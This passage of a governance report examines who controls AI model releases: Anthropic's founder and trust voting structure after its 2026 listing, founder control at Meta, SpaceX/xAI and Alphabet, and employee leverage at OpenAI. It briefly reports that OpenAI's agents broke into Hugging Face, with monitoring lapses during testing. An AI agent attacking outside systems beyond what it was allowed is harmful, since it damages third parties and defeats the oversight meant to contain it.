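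The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the combined Class A and Class F votes, so its number of votes changes with the Class A total. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share carries about 1,004 of the 2,004 total. If the company issues enough new shares to double the Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 2,008. Anthropic's founders could therefore sell most of their shares and keep 50.1% of the vote, whereas founders with ordinary supervoting shares gradually lose control as they sell or as the company issues stock to others.

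The founders also vote their own Class A shares individually. Financial Express puts each founder's stake at about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, or 1.6% of all votes. If all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the total. If they split four to three, the four still direct the 50.1%, so four founders who together own less than 13% of Class A can outvote everyone else, including the other three founders.

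If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum. For example, if one founder has left, the other six are split three to three over a shareholder proposal, and 60% of the Class A votes favour it, the Class F share also votes 60% in favour and the proposal passes. This is the only situation in which public investors can decide a general vote. Legal 500, writing for other lawyers, calls this rule an unexpected choice and predicts it will be the first thing shareholder advisers ask about.

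General shareholder votes don't cover decisions about models. The founders could use their votes to elect directors who favour caution or speed, or to defeat a shareholder proposal on safety testing, but not to order a release. Several founders are also executives, which gives them more direct influence over releases than their votes do.

### Counting the seven board seats

Press accounts differ on how many of the seven directors the trust elects. Some say four, but the Associated Press says three and reports that filling the seventh seat requires the consent of a committee the founders are likely to control.

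The prospectus supports a count of four directors elected by the trust. Its cover says that the Class T directors "together will constitute a majority" of the authorised board, which means at least four on a board of seven. But it says the trust only "generally has the authority" to elect and remove them. This leaves room for an exception, and thezvi, who read the filing closely, calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others. The best reading is that the disputed seat is a Class T seat that the trust cannot fill alone.

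| Seat | Director in October 2026 | Who fills it after the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | General vote, which the founders control |
| 2 | Daniela Amodei, president and board chair | General vote, which the founders control |
| 3 | Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist | General vote, which the founders control |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
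| 5 | Chris Liddell, former White House official | Trust |
| 6 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | Trust |
| 7 | Vacant | Trust, apparently only with the committee's consent |

Holders of preferred shares, which Anthropic had sold to investors in private funding rounds, elected Razavi. None of the five classes gives those investors a seat of their own, so her seat now depends on the general vote. By this count, the listing transferred one seat from investors to the founders, who can now fill three on their own, as can the trust. Either side needs the seventh director, or a director chosen by the other side, to win a vote of the full board.

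The vacant seventh board seat makes a tie possible. loops, which described the company's charter shortly before the listing, found that the chief executive could break ties on the board. If that rule is still in force, the vacancy helps Dario Amodei, and a committee under the founders' control could keep the seat empty by withholding consent.

The founders also have a say in choosing board candidates. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a listed company's nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

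### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard for an untested arrangement but did not publish the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how easily a few big investors might disband the trust.

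The charter in force before the listing contained no such clause. loops found only a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. He inferred that the investors' override must be in the trust agreement, which is private. That agreement also lets the company, and shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce its terms. This power is narrower than the override because it would make the trustees follow the agreement without changing it.

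By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, and the number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. A junior engineer who pledged a large holding could have more votes than a senior one who pledged none. This probably favours people who care about more than the share price, although they may still own plenty of stock and may trust the founders more than the trustees.

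It is unclear whether the investors' override also remained in force after the listing. Libnanews mentions only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. If the override did remain in force and counts votes in the ordinary way, outside investors could not use it without the founders, because all Class A holders together have 49.9% of the votes.

The power to overrule the trust has therefore passed, at least in practice, from investors to people who work at the company. This makes it less likely that anyone will abolish the trust to raise profits, but it also weakens the trust as a check on the founders. The employees' separate vote would protect the trustees only if staff sided with them against the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

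### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no time limit, but it depends on the founders staying. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

This would start only after five of the seven founders had left. Until then, those who remain keep all 50.1%, and if only three are left, any two of them can direct it. A founder's departure therefore gives each of the others more power. It could also make deadlock more common, since four or six members can split evenly.

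Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, which removes the joint power to overrule the trust. The trust can appoint its directors as long as the Class T share exists. thezvi concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic, at least in the sense that it will choose most of the people who run the company.

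The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Many American companies once used this arrangement to discourage takeovers, because someone who bought most of the shares could not replace the whole board at one meeting. Most large ones have since switched to electing every director each year. At Anthropic, the arrangement would delay a new majority shareholder who wanted either faster or slower releases.

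Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. These provisions protect the mission far less than the trust does, because the law on public benefit corporations gives directors great freedom in balancing public benefit against profit.

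### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in three weeks. The trustees have seen test results and think they show the model is too dangerous to release, but Dario Amodei disagrees. The prospectus sets no timetable for such a dispute, so the times below are estimates based on ordinary practice in Delaware companies.

The trustees can write to him and to the board the same day, but he does not have to do what they ask. The trust appoints directors and gives advice, while executives and the board decide on particular models under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.

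The next step is to persuade the directors, who could probably meet within a few days. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, owe their seats to the trust. They could question the safety staff and study the results before the full board met. But unlike OpenAI's SSC, this is a committee of the company's own board, so the other directors can normally overrule it.

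If all seven seats are filled, stopping the launch takes four votes, so the trust's three directors would need to persuade Razavi, one of the Amodeis or the seventh director. If the seventh seat is vacant and the others split three against three, the chief executive may be able to break the tie and release the model on schedule.

If the trust's own directors also sided with him, the trustees could replace them. Removing a director could take a day, since the trust holds the only share with a vote on the matter, but finding a qualified person willing to join the board during such a dispute would more likely take weeks or months. The new directors would owe their duties to Anthropic and could not promise the trustees their votes in advance. Customers would probably be using the model before the new directors had read the evidence.

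If the trust's directors find a fourth vote before the launch, the board can order the chief executive to postpone it and dismiss him if he refuses. He would lose his job but keep his seat as a director, because the founders control the vote on that seat. He could then ask the other founders and the employees to overrule the trust. If they needed a shareholders' meeting to do so, Delaware law would require at least ten days' notice, and a listed company would probably need a month or two to prepare. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime, unless the board changed its mind.

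The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, because that is the board's job. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives the trust power only over the board's membership. This limit makes sense because five trustees who could dismiss executives would soon be negotiating over budgets and launch dates, and they have neither the time nor the staff for that.

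The trust therefore cannot easily stop the release of a particular model at short notice. It can do more by choosing directors a year or two beforehand who will ask for test results early and, if necessary, vote against a launch. A chief executive who expects this scrutiny will consult the directors before setting a launch date, so outsiders may never hear of a disagreement.

### The company's case

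Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says the aim is to insulate them from market forces. Public shareholders can sell after a bad quarter, and a company worried about that might rush a model's release to improve the next quarter's results. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which is some evidence that they will keep following a common policy.

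The arrangement also spreads power more widely than control by a single founder would. Dario Amodei can lose a vote among the seven founders, and the trust can fill three board seats without him. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But the seven founders are close colleagues and two are siblings, so they may disagree less often than strangers would.

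The founders' finances give some support to the claim that they can afford to be careful. In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs the company $2.4 billion, and a founder with 3.2% of Class A would bear at most about $77 million of that. Because the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, the personal loss would be about $15 million, for someone whose shares were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. The pledge may also make founders less willing to delay, because a founder who expects to do a great deal of good with the money could regret losing any of it.

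### What investors give up

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt financial results, even over the long run, and that it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public benefit. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company also warns that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that their powers could prevent an unwanted takeover.

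Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* highlights a different warning, that competition, departures of senior staff or very fast growth could draw Anthropic away from its mission and damage the culture on which its success depends. Investors might therefore lose money whether or not the company follows its mission. thezvi thinks the document plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He notes its claim that the business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, work in which safety delays could hurt the business most.

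Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors would pay less for the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, particularly if that status attracted attention again, as it did in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Anthropic (2026), the listing closed on 20 November 2026, a day after trading began on Nasdaq, with the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private sale.

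That price was above the $70 to $78 range in the amended prospectus of 17 November, so the structure did not deter buyers. They might still have paid more for shares with effective votes, but nobody can observe that price. Legal 500 considers any such discount fair because Anthropic disclosed the founders' control before it first sold shares to the public.

Investors' loss of influence can also harm safety, because shareholders sometimes ask for more caution than managers want. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted activists who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Anthropic's founders could vote down a similar proposal about AI as easily as a demand for faster releases.

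### Good governance or AI safety?

thezvi has a different objection. To him the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with too little concern for AI safety in particular. Shah's field is global health and Bernanke's is economics. The directors whom the trust had chosen by October 2026 were a founder of a film-streaming company, a former White House official and the head of a drug company. The first group of trustees in 2023 did include Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on OpenAI's SSC, but he left the following year for a government post.

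Choosing directors mostly means judging people, and someone who has overseen a central bank or a large charity may do that better than a machine-learning researcher. Narasimhan's experience is also relevant, because drug companies have to test products for rare and serious harms before selling them. The objection is stronger in a dispute like the one above, where the trustees and their directors would have to decide whether worrying test results justified stopping a launch. The chief executive arguing against them would be an AI researcher himself, and his staff would have run the tests.

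The directors chosen by the trust also have a larger financial interest in the company than its trustees do. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and that a charitable fund he established was interested in buying up to $300 million more. Liddell, one of the two members of the safety and risk committee, proposed to buy $3 million of shares. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, a holding of that size would lose $150,000. That loss is unlikely to sway a wealthy man, but the trust was supposed to appoint directors who answered to people with no financial stake in the company.

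More technical trustees would help, and so would better information for the current ones. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could give the trust's directors a second opinion on a model before launch if they report to the board as well as to management.

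## Control by founders without an outside guardian: Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, can each outvote all other shareholders combined. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do the same at Alphabet, Google's parent company, if they vote together. None of the three companies has a nonprofit or trust that appoints directors to protect a mission.

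### How a founder outvotes everyone else

At all three companies, a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. Suppose a founder owns all the Class B shares, and these make up a fraction f of the company's stock. The founder's fraction of the votes is

10f / (1 + 9f)

This is more than one half when f is more than 1/11, so a founder needs just over 9% of the stock to control every general vote.

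According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026. He owned about 13.5% of the stock, based on the share counts in the same document. He could sell nearly a third of his shares, which would become ordinary Class A shares once sold, and still hold a majority of the votes.

Page and Brin control Alphabet by a narrower margin. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives Page 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so if they disagree, other shareholders decide. The two founders would lose their joint majority by selling about a tenth of their Class B shares. Alphabet avoids diluting their votes by paying employees and outside directors in Class C shares, which have no vote. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists 5.4 billion Class C shares. Brin owns about 360 million of them,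 according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), which brings his stake to about 5.9% of all Alphabet stock. Page's Class B shares alone make up 3.2% of the stock. A shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, puts the two founders' combined stake below 12%.

Of the founders at these three companies, Musk has the most secure control. Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, he held 12.3% of Class A shares, 93.6% of Class B shares and 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, put his expected share of the votes after the listing at about 82.4%. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board, so Musk could choose most of the directors even if his share of all votes fell below half. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which overseers of investment funds complained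 that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Because he holds most of the Class B shares, he can't be removed from these posts unless he votes for it.

| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82% | 42% in the fund overseers' letter; about half of Class A and B by the pre-listing figures |
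| Alphabet | Larry Page | 27.4% | At least 3.2% |
| Alphabet | Sergey Brin | 25.3% | About 5.9% |

### What caution costs the founder

In the earlier release example, a three-month delay costs the company a net $1.8 billion and spares outsiders $2.4 billion of expected harm. A founder with Zuckerberg's stake would bear about $243 million of that net cost. If he feels responsible for all the outside harm, he prefers to wait if he values avoiding a dollar of it at more than about 10 cents of his own money. The threshold is roughly 32 to 38 cents for Musk and 75 cents for a sole owner.

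Hart and Zingales's model of ethical shareholders does not produce this effect, because it assumes that people feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their stake. That assumption fits a small investor with one vote among millions better than it fits a founder who decides alone and whom the public associates with the result.

This is the best safety argument for founder control. The other shareholders in the example would lose about $1.56 billion from the delay, but they could not stop it or dismiss the person who ordered it. A chief executive without supervoting shares might expect a campaign to replace him.

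The same small stake also means that a founder bears little of the financial loss from a reckless release. Suppose a model has faults that would drive customers away, and releasing it now rather than later would leave the company $1 billion worse off. A board working for shareholders would wait. A founder with 13.5% of the stock would lose only $135 million by releasing it now, and might accept that loss to launch before a rival. Safety staff could take their objections to the directors, but the directors would know that the founder could vote them out for siding with the staff.

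Meta's board replies that its structure lets managers focus on the long term, and that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under stock-exchange rules. Those rules concern jobs and business ties with the company, but each director still needs Zuckerberg's votes to keep a seat. The board also cites studies in which companies with several share classes perform well, but these measure returns to shareholders and provide little evidence about harm to anyone else.

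### Meta's changes of course on open weights

Until 2026, Meta's main AI models were the Llama family, which it released with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. A developer can withdraw a closed model from its servers if someone finds a dangerous fault, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and users can remove that model's safeguards.

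In July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open models would be safer and better for the world than closed ones. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model, as Llama's successor. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer.

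Meta may have made these changes mainly for commercial reasons rather than for safety. A shareholder proposal printed in its proxy statement describes the company's strategy as using AI to earn more from its social networks, rather than charging for the models. A company with that strategy loses little by giving a model away, until the model is good enough that rivals would gain a lot from copying it. Whatever the reason, Zuckerberg could change the policy in either direction without a shareholder vote or an outside body's approval.

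### The Muse delay

On 15 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies this Muse as Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg said Meta had not asked other developers to delay first.

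ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises two reasons Zuckerberg gave why developers would be careful without being told to: users will reject agents that do not act as they intend, and companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. A company run only for its shareholders would accept both reasons. By Zuckerberg's account, then, the delay was good business, so it is not evidence that he gave up profit for safety.

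Zuckerberg is also the only source for this account, and he gave it after the event. He did not publish the test results or the original launch date, so readers cannot rule out that the agent was simply unfinished. The episode does show that a founder can postpone a major product for months without first persuading investors.

Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. That commitment could reduce risk more than a single delay, since it would slow the work that most worries Amodei and Paul Christiano, but nobody outside Meta can hold Zuckerberg to it.

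### How shareholder proposals on child safety fared

At Meta's annual meeting on 27 May, a shareholder proposal on child safety and executive pay won 3.4% of the votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. This was activist shareholders' last attempt before Meta's August 2026 settlement over children's safety.

Zuckerberg's shares account for much of that defeat, but not all of it. Meta does not publish results by share class, so outsiders must estimate how everyone else voted. Meta (2026) reported attendance equal to 5.18 billion votes, of which Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion. If he voted against every shareholder proposal and all the votes present were cast, the percentage support among other shareholders was 2.94 times the published percentage. The multiple would be somewhat higher if some of those votes were not cast.

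| Proposal in May 2026 | All votes | Estimate without Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 80% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 78% |
| Results published by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |
| Antisemitism and hate online | 6.6% | 19% |
| Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 10% |

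The three proposals that would have passed without Zuckerberg's votes all concerned shareholders' own rights. Proposals about harm to users or the public would still have failed, which gives some reason to doubt that ordinary shareholders would make Meta safer if they had equal votes.

The estimates may understate investors' concern, because investors have little reason to study a proposal that cannot pass, and some who cared about children may have disliked the link to executive pay. Support also varies widely between years. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, calculates that a 2025 proposal on online hate won more than 46%, but not a majority, of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg.

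### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a legal form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC). The company gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both purchases as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

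Losing benefit corporation status probably changed little about how xAI releases its models, because benefit corporation laws constrain directors only loosely and xAI's directors depended on Musk anyway. The change did remove a stated public purpose that critics could have cited against Musk.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. The next day, xAI launched a new version, Grok 4, on schedule and without a published safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, both safety researchers, publicly criticised the company for this. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a model card, a document describing tests and safeguards, in August, about six weeks after the launch. The critics had no means of delaying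 the launch. They worked for competitors, which gave them a motive to criticise xAI, though their own employers usually published such reports.

Musk has less financial need to hurry than he did then. *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that AI brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, much of it from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Alphabet. That rental income would continue even if the next Grok were late. In September 2026 Musk also backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Infobae. His support did not commit SpaceX to anything, but if he meant it, he has the votes and the money to delay a release.

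### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. For several years, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders.

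A separate structure for DeepMind might have placed a mission guardian between Alphabet and its most advanced models. DeepMind sought one after its sale to Google, but could not insist on it because Google owned all of the company and paid its costs. DeepMind's founders had no votes to withhold, and their only real threat was to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their unusual structures into their founding documents or early agreements with investors, when they still had something to offer in exchange.

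Google now approves releases of Gemini, its main family of models, inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, when a model reaches a capability level that the framework treats as dangerous, an internal governance body must find the safeguards adequate before general release. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to the board. In October 2025 the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee made up entirely of independent directors. Alphabet describes the committee's job as helping the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. This role is much weaker than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

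Page and Brin are Alphabet directors, and if they agreed, they could use their votes to replace a board they found too cautious or too careless. But neither is chief executive, so Alphabet should behave more like an ordinary company than Meta or SpaceX does, as long as the two founders leave releases to Pichai.

### When the founder changes his mind

At Meta and SpaceX, the founder's opinion should predict releases better than the views of directors or investors. Policy can reverse when the founder changes his mind, even if the owners, costs and risks stay the same. Zuckerberg's essays on open models fit this pattern, although technology and competition changed in the same period and could explain some of the shift. At Anthropic, by contrast, a founder with a new view must persuade three others before Founder LLC's votes change.

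Investors can sell their shares, which reduces a founder's wealth but doesn't remove him. Supporters of equal voting at Meta write in the proxy statement that alarm over AI spending cut the company's value by $214 billion in October 2025. Zuckerberg would have lost about $29 billion of that. Seven months later, according to Barchart (2026), he told the annual meeting about four major opportunities for Meta, all tied to AI.

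Company law restrains founders more firmly when they have an interest in both sides of a deal. SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk also runs, have each formed a special committee to consider a merger, and Musk has said that his conflict of interest prevents him from joining their discussions. Releasing a model creates no such conflict, so he doesn't have to leave that decision to a committee. Shareholders can still sue directors who fail to supervise the company, and regulators can impose fines. Meta's shareholders sued over privacy, and the case settled for $190 million in November 2025. But lawsuits and fines usually come after the harm. Before a launch, the employees who build and test the model are best placed to change a founder's mind.

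## What employees can block or force

Employees at an AI developer don't vote on releases, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reserves board seats for them. But they build, test and run the models, so executives and directors cannot easily carry out a decision that most employees reject. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used this power to get their dismissed chief executive reinstated. Employees who have since tried to slow AI development have achieved much less.

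### Where the power comes from

Few people know how to train a leading model, and rivals hire them quickly. In January 2026, Barret Zoph told Mira Murati, who runs the AI developer Thinking Machines, that he was thinking of leaving. She dismissed him two days later, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was hiring him. By the next day, at least two more of her researchers were reportedly leaving, one for OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). California law makes such moves easier by voiding most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

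One researcher's departure seldom changes a company's decision, but a threat by hundreds to resign can. Each of them will hesitate to resign without knowing who else would leave. A public letter with names helps because everyone who signs can see how many others have signed.

Employees also know things that directors and regulators don't, such as which tests a model failed and which warnings managers ignored, but this knowledge alone doesn't let them force anyone to act. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case, drawn from a letter by 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times. According to the letter, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast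 so that the models could ship on time.

### How shares pull the other way

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so employees lose money when a delay lowers the company's value. The loss from one delay is usually small. Suppose an OpenAI employee holds $5 million of shares at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The three-month delay in the earlier example costs the company $2.4 billion, or about 0.28% of its value, so the employee loses about $14,000. A crisis that might break up the company puts the whole $5 million at risk. Shares therefore give staff much more reason to oppose a threat to the company's survival than to oppose a single delay.

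Employees usually receive their shares over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave early. This makes resigning in protest expensive, unless a new employer makes up the loss.

At an unlisted company, staff can generally sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Staff waiting for a sale have a reason to avoid a public dispute that could lower the price or cancel the sale. The same is true before a stock-market listing, which OpenAI is now planning. Underwriters usually bar staff from selling for some months after a listing. Once employees have sold, they depend less on the share price and can better afford to resign, so a listing may make staff more cautious about speaking out at first and less cautious later. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, will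 be an early test, although its staff's Class E votes depend, unusually, on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). The directors chose their own successors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff.

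On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as the board's chair. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day. Victor and Efrati's *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* reported that three senior researchers did too: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor; and Aleksander Madry, whose team assessed the potential risks of AI.

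On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman had not been dismissed for wrongdoing or over the company's safety, security or financial practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Altman came to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who had wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

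On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter demanding that it reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for all of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. A senior Microsoft executive then promised to match the employees' pay.

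The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and agreed to an investigation into the events. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*), and the share sale went ahead.

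### What the board knew and what staff knew

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old directors had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. They found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

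Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board could not have supervised that release, whatever its legal powers.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

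These events show that a mission guardian's legal power can fail. By Monday, the directors still had every legal right they had held on Friday, but they risked controlling a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer was crucial because it let employees threaten to leave without giving up their pay or their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that "there was no turning back" after directors focused on safety left.

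However, the directors' own mistakes explain much of the failure. They had 52 pages of allegations but gave staff one vague sentence, and they had no plan for keeping the support of Microsoft or the senior researchers. WilmerHale and Sutskever both fault the process. WilmerHale's client was the board that replaced the old one, but Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and had less reason to criticise it. The directors had kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would work against them if he found out, but this no longer applied once they had dismissed him.

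The employees' letter is good evidence that they wanted OpenAI to survive under Altman, but weak evidence that he deserved to keep his job. On the most charitable reading, they protected OpenAI from a board that was about to destroy it, and they had good grounds to think the company was in danger. But they could not judge the accusations against Altman, because few of them had seen the evidence. They also stood to lose a lucrative share sale, and with nine in ten colleagues signing, some probably signed to avoid standing out.

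The board did not dismiss Altman to stop a release, so nobody knows whether staff would have revolted if it had blocked one. Delaying a model for three months threatens employees much less than removing their chief executive and possibly destroying the company. This may be one reason OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reported no pushback when it requested delays.

### Resigning over safety

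Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

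These departures drew attention to OpenAI's safety work but did not restore the teams. A resignation hurts a company most when the company needs that person's work to earn money, and executives who want to move fast may not miss a researcher who argues for delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites a count of twelve executive departures in 2026. Many of those executives had commercial jobs, so not every departure is a protest about safety.

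Jacob Coxon had more influence when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a real chance of their products wiping out humanity. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he had been shaken days earlier by a report on the Hugging Face attack from the research organisation METR. Soon after his warning, Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed "pacing", or deliberate limits on how fast AI advances. His resignation can't be the only cause of their endorsements, because the attack had already alarmed the public and Altman had spoken of slowing down in July.

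### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of rival companies have also acted together. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The signatories believed that officials were using each company's fear of the other to pressure it, and they wanted staff at both companies to know each other's positions.

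A larger group published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling how fast AI advances once it can automate its own research. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

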